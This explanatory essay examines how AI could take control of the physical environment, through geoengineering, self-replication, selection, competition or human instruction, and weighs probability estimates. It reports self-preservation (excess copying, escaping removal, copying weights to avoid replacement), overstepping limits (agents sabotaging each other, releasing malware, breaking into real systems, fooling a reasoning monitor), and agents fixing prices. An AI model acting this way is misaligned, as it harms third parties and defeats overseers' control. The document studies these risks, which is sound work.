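- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it are gone.

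They wrote that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, because making dangerous gases on a large scale would attract attention and whoever did it would have to hide it deliberately. This does not contradict the heat budget, which concerns a machine industry far larger than any that exists.

The fourth requirement seems too strict for geoengineering. An AI spreading a disease would have to survive long enough to reach the last isolated communities, but gases in the air would keep trapping heat even if every machine had stopped. According to The Sociable, the report's minimum capabilities for geoengineering alone are large-scale control of chemical manufacturing, concealment and intent. They do not include independence from human maintainers. An AI could therefore do permanent damage using factories that people run if it deceived them for long enough, although it would probably destroy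 itself along with the society that powered it.

RAND's findings are also less reassuring about the environment than they sound, because its standard is total extinction. If climate change forced the survivors to live near the poles, humanity would not be extinct but would have lost most of the planet.

Vermeer's team argued against halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. The team instead favoured reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful warming chemicals, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research. Restricting the chemicals is especially sensible because it would also protect people from human attackers.

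### An AI that intends harm

Most of RAND's requirements describe an AI that people have already lost control of. An AI that could direct a large chemical industry, deceive its operators and resist shutdown would have many other ways to harm people, most of them quicker than heating the atmosphere. A hostile AI would therefore have little reason to choose this method unless its goal was specifically to make the planet uninhabitable.

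Hiding the project would be difficult but not impossible, since human producers have already hidden a smaller one. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. The next year researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by the end of 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The response took about seven years, and nearly all of that time passed before scientists noticed the problem.

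More monitoring stations would shorten that delay considerably, because they can detect a gas long before it causes most of its warming. The Royal Society notes that the climate takes decades to centuries to settle after a change in greenhouse gases. People who discovered a release partway through could also offset some of the heat by reflecting sunlight, if they had a fleet ready. They would have to keep doing this for as long as the gases lasted, and would risk termination shock if they stopped.

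### An AI that manages the climate

A more ordinary danger, which requires no harmful intent, arises if people ask an AI system to run a cooling programme and later find that they cannot do without it. The operator of such a programme would have to decide how much material to release, where and when, and correct those decisions as the climate responded. Researchers already use simple control programs for this in climate simulations. After each simulated year, the program compares temperatures with a target and adjusts the releases at several latitudes. These programs follow fixed formulas, but an obvious next step would be an AI system that also took account of rainfall, harvests and ocean currents.

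Recent research deals mostly with AI as a tool for studying the climate, not as a manager of it. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out the work needed before anyone could use aerosol injection responsibly. This work includes fast approximations of climate models, which researchers increasingly build with machine learning. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed simulations so that more people can examine the local effects. Recent work on who would decide to use the technology, including work by Lazard and by Horton and colleagues, concentrates on states and companies. The scenario of an AI managing the climate is therefore largely an extrapolation from what researchers know about termination shock.

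If an AI managed the climate badly, people might take a long time to find out. The Royal Society warns that, because the climate varies naturally, it could take decades to detect the effect of a cooling programme on surface temperatures with confidence. Nobody could say for certain how much worse a particular drought would have been without the programme. An AI whose only goal was to hold the average global temperature steady could also achieve it while disrupting the rains that hundreds of millions of people depend on.

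If people still controlled the aircraft, they could replace the AI without stopping the cooling. They could switch it off and keep flying to last year's schedule while they worked out what to do. The results would be less precise, but there would be no termination shock. People would be unable to switch the AI off safely only if it also controlled the planes, the supply of material and the measurements, and nobody else remembered how to run them. They could avoid this by keeping spare aircraft, trained crews and separate instruments, and by regularly practising without the AI. However, after 30 years in which the system had worked, governments might gradually cut spending on these precautions.

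### A state or company that uses AI to act alone

A group of people could also keep full control of an AI and use it to change the climate against everyone else's wishes. Most of the world would then lose some control of its environment to that group.

AI could help with the technical side of such a project, for example by speeding up the design of aircraft and engines, or by predicting regional effects well enough to persuade a government that its country would benefit. It would do much less to overcome opposition. In Horton and colleagues' example, pressure would restrain India because India needs imports, and better AI would not by itself remove that need. Such pressure would stop working only if AI made a country self-sufficient or gave it a decisive military advantage.

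Horton and colleagues tested their view against three disputes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported research in Antarctica, and it went ahead. Both came to oppose nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the tests eventually stopped. They disagreed about Project West Ford, an American plan to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the needles, but the United States launched them anyway in 1963.

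Three cases chosen to illustrate a theory are weak evidence for it, which the paper partly acknowledges by calling its conclusions provisional. The nuclear case also shows how slowly pressure can work. The superpowers signed their test ban in 1963, but France did not announce its switch to underground tests until 1974, and China continued atmospheric tests until 1980. If a cooling programme continued for 17 years despite opposition from both superpowers, stopping it would by then be dangerous.

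Private investment in aerosol injection is growing, according to Zarakas and colleagues. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper linked to the aerosol injection company Stardust, argues that deployment would be premature. It proposes particles that scientists could trace to their source, so that states could see who had released them. This would help countries that had agreed to cooperate, though Stardust has a commercial interest in the idea. A secretive actor could use ordinary particles instead, but large fleets of high-flying aircraft would be much harder to disguise.

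Governments have made little progress on rules for reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the practice and adopted neither. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), many US state legislatures considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate it. A state ban does not prevent another country from cooling the whole planet.

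### Whether people would have time to respond

Climate change is slow, which favours people in all three scenarios. Reflective's roadmap allows 2 to 3 years for basic research, 4 to 8 for small outdoor experiments and 4 to 11 for tests of how particles spread around the world. If these phases ran one after another, it would take 10 to 22 years before anyone started to cool the planet. AI could shorten the modelling, but not a field campaign that has to observe the stratosphere for several years.

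A reckless actor would skip most of this research, which exists to make the technology safer. The actor would still need years to develop the aircraft, build the fleet and secure airbases in the tropics or subtropics. Only the cooling would be fast, since it could begin within months of the first large releases. People who wanted to prevent the cooling would therefore have to act during construction, when satellites and intelligence agencies could detect the work but the climate had not yet changed.

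An AI's speed would help it little with this physical work. Speed would matter more when people tried to stop the project, for example if the AI could shut down communications or mislead inspectors whenever they came close.

As with accidental damage, early warning helps only if people still control the industry involved. A hostile AI would need to control a great deal of industry before it could begin large-scale geoengineering, so the geoengineering would usually be a result of lost human control. The exception is a secret release from factories that people run, which could permanently end human control over the climate while everyone believed they were still in charge.

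Geoengineering is more likely to cause a loss of control when people start it themselves. Once started, a cooling programme could not be safely stopped for decades. If an AI became the only system able to run it, that AI would be very hard to switch off, whatever its goals.

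## Why AI systems would use these powers

An AI system that could copy itself, run factories or alter the climate would still leave people's environment alone unless something led it to use those powers. People who take the danger seriously offer four explanations of what that might be:

- Goals: an AI system works out that survival, copies and resources would help it do whatever it is trying to do.
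- Selection: the systems that spread most become common, whatever their makers built them for.
- Competition: companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind.
- Instruction: a person tells an AI system to do it.

Any one of them would supply a motive, so a critic who refutes one has not refuted the others.

### Goals

In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system's goals could lead it to use these powers. He imagined a robot whose only purpose is to play chess well. If it can reason about how to win more games, it will notice that it cannot win any while it is off, and that extra computers would help it find better moves. He concluded that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself.

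Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals: to survive, keep its final goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different ends converge on the same means.

A simple calculation shows why many people find it convincing that AI systems would avoid being switched off. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being switched off ranks first one time in ten, so staying on is better for 90 per cent of possible goals. With 99 other outcomes, staying on is better for 99 per cent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

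David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects that although it is easy to show that power would be useful for most goals, it does not follow that an AI system would pursue power, still less that it would pursue so much that people permanently lost control. Money is useful for almost any human goal, yet few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and most people care about other things as well. Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the mathematical results do not show this either. An obvious weakness of the calculation above is that developers do not choose goals at random. They train systems to accept correction, and a successfully trained system would rank being switched off on request quite highly.

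Thorstad's objection is a good one, but it leaves open how often the training will fail. That depends on how real systems behave.

#### Extra copies under pressure

Most replication tests began with an instruction to replicate, but *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) left that instruction out. The team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested 21 models on a cluster, a group of computers on which an agent can start or stop copies of a service. Each agent ran as one of these services. In one task, too many requests were arriving and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service and the agent had to keep it available. Each model attempted each task ten times.

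The researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than the task needed. These are some of the results:

| Model | Too many copies when overloaded | Too many copies when under threat of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

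The table supports the conclusion that many models make too many copies of themselves in some situations, and that how a model behaves in one situation is a poor guide to how it behaves in another. Claude Sonnet 4 was perfectly restrained in one task and among the worst in the other, while Qwen2.5-72B did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than the table supports, that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

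These agents were probably not trying to preserve themselves. They had been told to keep a service running, and adding copies is the usual fix for an overloaded service. The Claude and OpenAI models ran outside the cluster, and the agents reached them over the internet, so a new "replica" of Claude was one more program sending questions to the same model. In the removal task, the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the agent set up a separate installation that the automatic process would not touch, which they call "escape".

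Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing self-preservation when they forbade agents to use the cluster's resources. In a second version, they also told agents that any agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. With the ban alone, o4-mini made copies in two of ten attempts, compared with three when the threat was added. The researchers describe this as a concerning tendency to disregard limits when survival is at stake, but a difference of one attempt in ten could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies in either version. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every attempt in both, although the researchers write that the Claude models stopped.

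Some of the excess copying is probably due to incompetence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that in a 2026 run of the removal test, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies in total, the most of any model, but completed the task in only 20 per cent of attempts.

Apollo Research found more direct evidence in December 2024, when it gave models a goal and let them find documents saying that their developers were about to replace them with a model that had a different goal. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 occasionally tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. Current models can therefore follow Omohundro's reasoning from a goal to self-preservation, at least when a test gives them a strong goal and an obvious threat.

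#### Agents that fought over a computer

A clearer case of instrumental convergence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). The researchers had three agents, all running the same model, rewrite a program on a shared computer. They told each agent to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model and watched for up to four hours.

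Agents running every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked each other out of the computer, disguised their own programs and released self-replicating malware that became more aggressive as the conflict went on. None of the models copied itself.

Nobody had asked these agents to take control of the computer. They did so because control would help them finish a harmless task, much as Omohundro predicted for the chess robot. The researchers had built the conflict into the instructions, since only one language could win. But with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already shut the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. With the older Sonnet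 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in a victory by force or did not end at all. The better model usually stopped trying to seize control once it understood why the other agents were in the way.

#### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The incidents involved seven runs, in each of which a single agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe.

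In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as a simulation. When the researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often.

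Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. It found no attempt to hide what happened, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In some cases the models tried to end the exercise, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to keep running.

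Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it looked for money to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service and returned to its task. Seeking resources as a means to a goal fits Omohundro and Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence, but Mythos 5 sought only what the next step required, which fits Thorstad's objection.

Anthropic was assessing its own products and has already revised its assessment once. In July, it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. METR has since begun an independent investigation. The evidence on concealment is also stronger for what the models did than for what they believed. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the attack, because that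 reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's agents coordinated during the break-in at Hugging Face, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. Adding more agents therefore does not guarantee that one will object.

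In all these incidents, the agents were trying to finish a job people had given them. An agent like this could do great damage in an afternoon, but it has no reason to spend decades taking over land and industry, because its job ends. That protection would weaken if people gave such agents open-ended jobs, such as running a company at a profit. The agent would then need to keep running, and to have money and computers, for as long as the company existed.

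### Selection

Agents might also come to spread and resist removal without reasoning about goals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that any population, living or not, will evolve if its members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies make many different models and base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some models far more widely than others.

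Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those that spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. In one of his examples, a company is more likely to remove an AI system that is easy to switch off than one built so deeply into its daily work that removing it would be a nuisance.

Even a modest difference of this sort adds up. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's agents are the awkward kind. Each month the company removes 10 per cent of its ordinary agents but only 5 per cent of the awkward ones, and replaces them by copying remaining agents at random. The ratio of awkward to ordinary agents rises by about 5.6 per cent a month so, without anyone wanting it, half of the agents are awkward after about seven years.

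The best objection is that people do the selecting. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and companies can likewise buy obedient agents and discard the rest. In the example, a company that checked for awkward agents and removed 15 per cent of them a month would make them rarer. Hendrycks replies that customers can select only for what they can see, so they may end up with agents that merely seem honest and useful. Customers under pressure may also prefer bad behaviour. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and will sometimes make more money. So whether people end up with obedient systems depends on how well they can measure obedience and how much profit they will give up for it.

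#### Whether copies could evolve by themselves

Selection would be more dangerous if AI systems could evolve with no human customers involved. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether they can. Most of the experiments used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models in most replication tests. Each model produced a short text containing program code, which trained a new model to produce the same text. Mistakes in the text acted as mutations, which later generations inherited.

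These models evolved to copy their text more accurately. Hintze started one population of 100 from a deliberately poor replicator that made exact copies only 5.5 per cent of the time, and after 16 generations the rate was 92 per cent. In another experiment, a line of models took 107 steps to evolve a perfect solution to a simple game about catching falling blocks, which took an hour and a quarter on one GPU.

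Selection could also destroy a population. When Hintze chose parents purely by how fast they replicated, a mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places in one generation. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

The results were different when the models copied their weights directly, with small random changes. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes built up too fast. In 12 populations, however, a mutation disabled the line of code that made further mutations. Every later copy was perfect, so these populations survived but stopped evolving. Animals and plants cannot stop mutating in this way, because no organism copies its genes without error.

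An agent that sends its weights to another machine makes an exact copy, so a thousand generations of copying would leave the model unchanged. A large model could instead train a new one on its own output, but Hintze found that this was slow and lost much of the original's ability. After two or three days on a single GPU, a child of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest real language models, had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests.

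This is a good reason to doubt that escaped copies of a large model would evolve into something new, but it does not refute Hendrycks's argument. Exact copying produces no variation, but companies regularly release new models, and selection can act on the differences between them. Copies with identical weights can also differ in the notes and instructions they carry, which is how Zhou and Freeman's small models improved from one generation to the next. Hintze mentions an untested possibility that a model could copy its weights and then train the copy on a collection of texts that it passes on and varies. Hintze is also concerned about tiny models, because a small replicator selected to exploit a security flaw could already be built at very little cost.

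### Competition

Companies could give up control to AI systems that did not seek it and were not evolving. Tallinn suggested to Manifold that people who find it hard to picture an AI improving itself should picture an AI company instead. The company automates one role after another, dismisses the people who held them and finally replaces its chief executive. After the last person leaves, it goes on developing AI as before. Robots then build the data centres and eventually guard them, at which point people could no longer prevent more from being built. As more people lose their jobs, businesses also have less reason to serve them.

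The pressure to remove slow humans could be strong. Suppose a deal needs five approvals, one after another, and a person takes an eight-hour working day for each while an AI system takes a minute.

| People left in the chain | Time for one deal | Faster than with one more person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | |
| 4 | About 4 days | 1.25 times |
| 3 | About 3 days | 1.3 times |
| 2 | About 2 days | 1.5 times |
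| 1 | About 1 day | 2 times |
| 0 | 5 minutes | Nearly 100 times |

Replacing the first person with AI saves a fifth of the time, which a cautious company might forgo, but replacing the last makes the company nearly a hundred times faster. The company therefore has the strongest incentive to replace the only person who could still refuse a deal. This applies in fields where speed wins customers, such as share trading. The incentive is much weaker where customers want someone to be accountable, such as in surgery.

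#### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, March 2021) describes a scenario driven by the same pressure. Software for managing staff becomes so good that companies without it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, property and power begin to trade mainly with one another, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People do well at first because goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody can prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't follow the companies' transactions, which no longer pass through banks. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to shut down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

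Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, while countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. The ending is the same each time because competition pushes the economy towards it, no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. By the same reasoning, making one company or one AI system safe would not change where the economy was heading.

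The story is weakest in its claim that the companies' board members cannot tell whether their own firms still serve people. If the AI systems answered questions honestly and obeyed orders, the boards could find out and order a halt. The story therefore depends partly on AI systems that do not share their owners' goals, or that nobody understands, so it is less independent of the argument from goals than it appears. Competition could still make each board reluctant to halt first.

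Competition between AI systems may also be weaker than Critch assumes. In Anthropic's August study, groups of three to eight agents sold identical goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost at once, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny without any channel. Firms that collude are under less pressure to dismiss their last human manager, but they also serve customers poorly.

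#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to the whole of society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and have received roughly that share for over a century, while consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Even a harsh government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it cannot neglect them entirely.

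If AI replaces human work, institutions will no longer depend on people to do it. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and rich AI companies can pay for political influence that protects them from regulation. Institutions that might have corrected each other lose their reasons to do so. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and capabilities improve gradually.

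Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but their influence shrinks. Suppose AI systems direct 1 per cent of all spending, and the amount they spend doubles every year while people's own spending grows by 3 per cent. After ten years, people spend a third more than they did but direct less than 12 per cent of all spending. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines make more profitable use of these resources.

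*Gradual Disempowerment* is persuasive about incentives but less so about how far they would change society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled when AI could do most jobs but not all of them, the remaining workers would have more bargaining power than before, because the rest of the economy would depend on them. Robots cannot yet do general repair work, for instance, so a strike by maintenance staff could stop an otherwise automated economy.

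#### Owners, voters and the law

The main reply to all three accounts is that machines do not own anything. An automated company's profits go to its shareholders, who are people or institutions acting for people and who can dismiss its managers. In the spending example, people's share would not fall if the AI systems were spending on their owners' behalf. Governments can tax the profits and distribute the revenue. They can also require people to stay in charge, as British law already does to some extent by requiring every company to have at least one human director.

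These protections are real but uneven. Ownership protects only people who own shares, and many people own none. A human director who signs whatever the software recommends satisfies the law without controlling anything. Voters are better able to demand stronger protections before most of the automation happens, while governments still depend on them.

Tallinn gave Manifold human cloning as an example of such restraint. Companies could probably have made money from it, but people decided against it and it did not happen. Tallinn admits that this was in some ways an easier case. A country that bans cloning gives up very little, whereas one that bans automation might give up much of its economic growth and fall behind its rivals.

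Nuclear weapons, which Tallinn also mentions, are a closer parallel because they give their owners a great advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Restraint worked fairly well, but it took treaties, inspections and decades of diplomacy, and it relied on materials that are hard to make and easy to count. AI companies have so far shown less restraint. Tallinn also told Manifold that no company can slow the race by stopping alone, because the others would carry on. He did name one encouraging example of restraint, Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay the release of its Mythos model.

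#### Military competition

Armed forces face the same choice about speed, with higher stakes. Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval, because a person would be too slow. If one side's drones choose targets in a second and the other side's wait a minute for approval, the slower side may lose all its drones before anyone approves a target. Hendrycks expects such pressures to produce agents that deceive and seek power, because those abilities are useful in a conflict.

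Generals have a strong reason to resist weapons that might ignore orders, because such weapons endanger their own side. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can easily check what the other's software does, and both already wanted to keep that decision for people. They are less likely to agree to slow down drones or cyber defences, where delay does more harm.

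### Human instruction

The remaining explanation is that a person tells the AI system to use these powers, so the system needs no motive of its own. A criminal or a government could order an agent to replicate, as researchers did in most of the replication tests. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, somebody set up an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing more. The agent failed because it was incompetent, and models have improved a great deal since.

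A person can also supply whatever abilities the system lacks. If an AI system is excellent at breaking into computers but poor at long-term planning, for example, its operator can do the planning. Dangerous combinations of people and AI could therefore appear before any AI system is dangerous by itself. These combinations would have weaknesses that an independent system would not, because the people involved have to communicate, buy equipment and trust one another, and the police know how to investigate groups that do this.

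The best objection is that hardly anybody wants this outcome. Someone who uses AI to seize power normally wants a habitable planet to rule. If that person kept control of the machines, most people would lose control of their environment to another human being rather than to AI. The exceptions are people who would welcome the replacement of humanity. Hendrycks quotes prominent researchers who regard it as natural or even desirable, and Tallinn told Manifold he guessed that 10 or 15 per cent of people in leading AI companies might think this way. But accepting such a future in theory is very different from ordering a machine to bring it about.

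People could cause this outcome without wanting it, by releasing something they then lose control of. The US and British governments blame Russia's armed forces for the 2017 NotPetya worm, which targeted Ukraine but spread around the world and hit companies in Russia too. An AI agent released for a similar attack could choose new targets and find ways around obstacles, so it might stray further from its original target and be harder to stop.

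### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The four explanations differ in how quickly people would lose control and in what they might notice beforehand:

| Explanation | Likely pace | Possible warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, in a patient AI system | Sudden | Few, because it would behave well until it was strong enough |
| Goals, in a reckless AI system | Sudden, but probably early and limited | Incidents like the break-ins of 2026 |
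| Selection | Gradual | Systems that become harder to remove with each generation |
| Economic competition | Gradual | People making a shrinking share of decisions |
| Military competition | Gradual preparation, then possibly sudden | Weapons that no longer wait for approval |
| Human instruction | Usually sudden | The usual signs of a criminal or military plot |

A patient AI system is the most dangerous kind, because its attack might be the first clear sign that anything was wrong. The behaviour of models in 2026 looks much more reckless than patient. Tallinn suggested to Manifold that people might meet a system that is only just able to sustain itself or do massive damage, and is inclined to try, before they meet one they cannot stop. Such a system might well fail, which would be a warning, but it could still do severe damage. Developers who then trained away only the visible recklessness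 might be left with systems that were better at waiting until they could succeed.

Gradual loss is harder to recognise because there may be no attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. It can still end suddenly, because small disruptions weaken society until a crisis that people could once have managed becomes a catastrophe. For example, a country might automate its power grid over 20 years, stop training engineers, and discover during a storm that nobody knows how to run the grid by hand.

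An off switch is useful against a single misbehaving system, but it does little against an automated economy that people depend on, because switching it off would hurt them first. People would need to decide in advance which powers to keep, and check whether they still have them. For instance, a government could require operators to run a power grid without AI for one day each year, and treat a failure as a reason to stop automating the grid further.

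## How likely the whole argument is

People permanently lose the physical environment to machines, against their will, only if all five premises are true. The argument can therefore be improbable even when each premise looks plausible. If the premises are independent of one another, the chance of all five is their separate chances multiplied together:

| Chance of each premise | Chance of all five |
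|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Someone who finds every premise slightly more likely than not should, on this arithmetic, think the conclusion very unlikely.

The premises are not independent, however, because one advance in AI could make several of them true at once. A system that could do any skilled job would be better at breaking into computers, running factories and deceiving inspectors. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of becoming this capable, and each premise has a 90 per cent chance of being true if it does and a 10 per cent chance if it does not. Each premise then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 30 per cent, instead of the 3 per cent it would be if they were independent.

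Better AI could also make some premises less likely, because defenders would have it too and more capable models may behave better. When Anthropic set agents to work on a shared computer, older models fought, but the newer Mythos 5 usually made a truce.

Proponents add that a motive could come from several sources. If goals, selection, competition and human instruction each had an independent 30 per cent chance of supplying a motive, the chance that at least one did would be 76 per cent. But this would not make the argument's other four premises more likely. If each of those has a 50 per cent chance, raising the chance of a motive from 30 to 76 per cent raises the probability of the whole argument only from about 2 per cent to 5.

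Any such figure also needs a date. Self-sufficiency requires robots that can do skilled repairs and chip plants that run without people, and neither exists. Someone could reasonably give self-sufficiency a tiny chance by 2030 and a large one by 2100. The full conclusion depends on self-sufficiency, so it cannot be more likely than self-sufficiency by the same date.

### Carlsmith, Soares and the number of steps

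The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the danger into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Soares (2021) gave much higher probabilities in response to an early version, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

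| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible | 65% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
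| All six | 5% | 69% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even though the premises are related, because each one is the probability that a premise is true given that the earlier ones are.

Soares suspected that the method had pushed Carlsmith's answer down. People who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each step a probability of about 50 per cent. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.5 per cent, and multiplying three gives 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. He argued that if the first few steps come true, some common cause is probably at work, and the later steps should then be close to certain.

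The estimate also depends on which outcome one splits into steps. Soares gave an example in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, humanity has a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Giving each step a cautious probability therefore makes catastrophe look likely when survival is the outcome being split.

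Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if they had only 15 years but the problem was easy. Some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought that if a common cause links the steps, the argument should state that cause as a premise. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how much it requires.

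The argument has no single correct number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with an extra claim, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. But the number of steps explains little of the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares. With a three-step version, Soares's estimate rose from 69 to 77 per cent, while Carlsmith's stayed at about 5 per cent. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain unsafe ones. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for those two premises alone, his total would rise from 5 to 27 per cent.

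Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent a year later, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report.

Neither man estimated the chance that humans lose control over the environment. Their premises cover a takeover that leaves the air and oceans unharmed, but not an economy of obedient machines that gradually occupies the land people need.

### Surveys and forecasts

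The same difficulty affects the larger surveys. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and 80 experts estimated various dangers and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. The median AI expert gave about 3 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2 and 12 per cent. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer over months of argument.

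Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of timing, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction, which also depend on how people would respond.

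Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They collected the answers in October 2023 and published them in January 2024. About 15 per cent of the people they contacted replied, and different groups answered slightly different questions:

| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
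| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19% |
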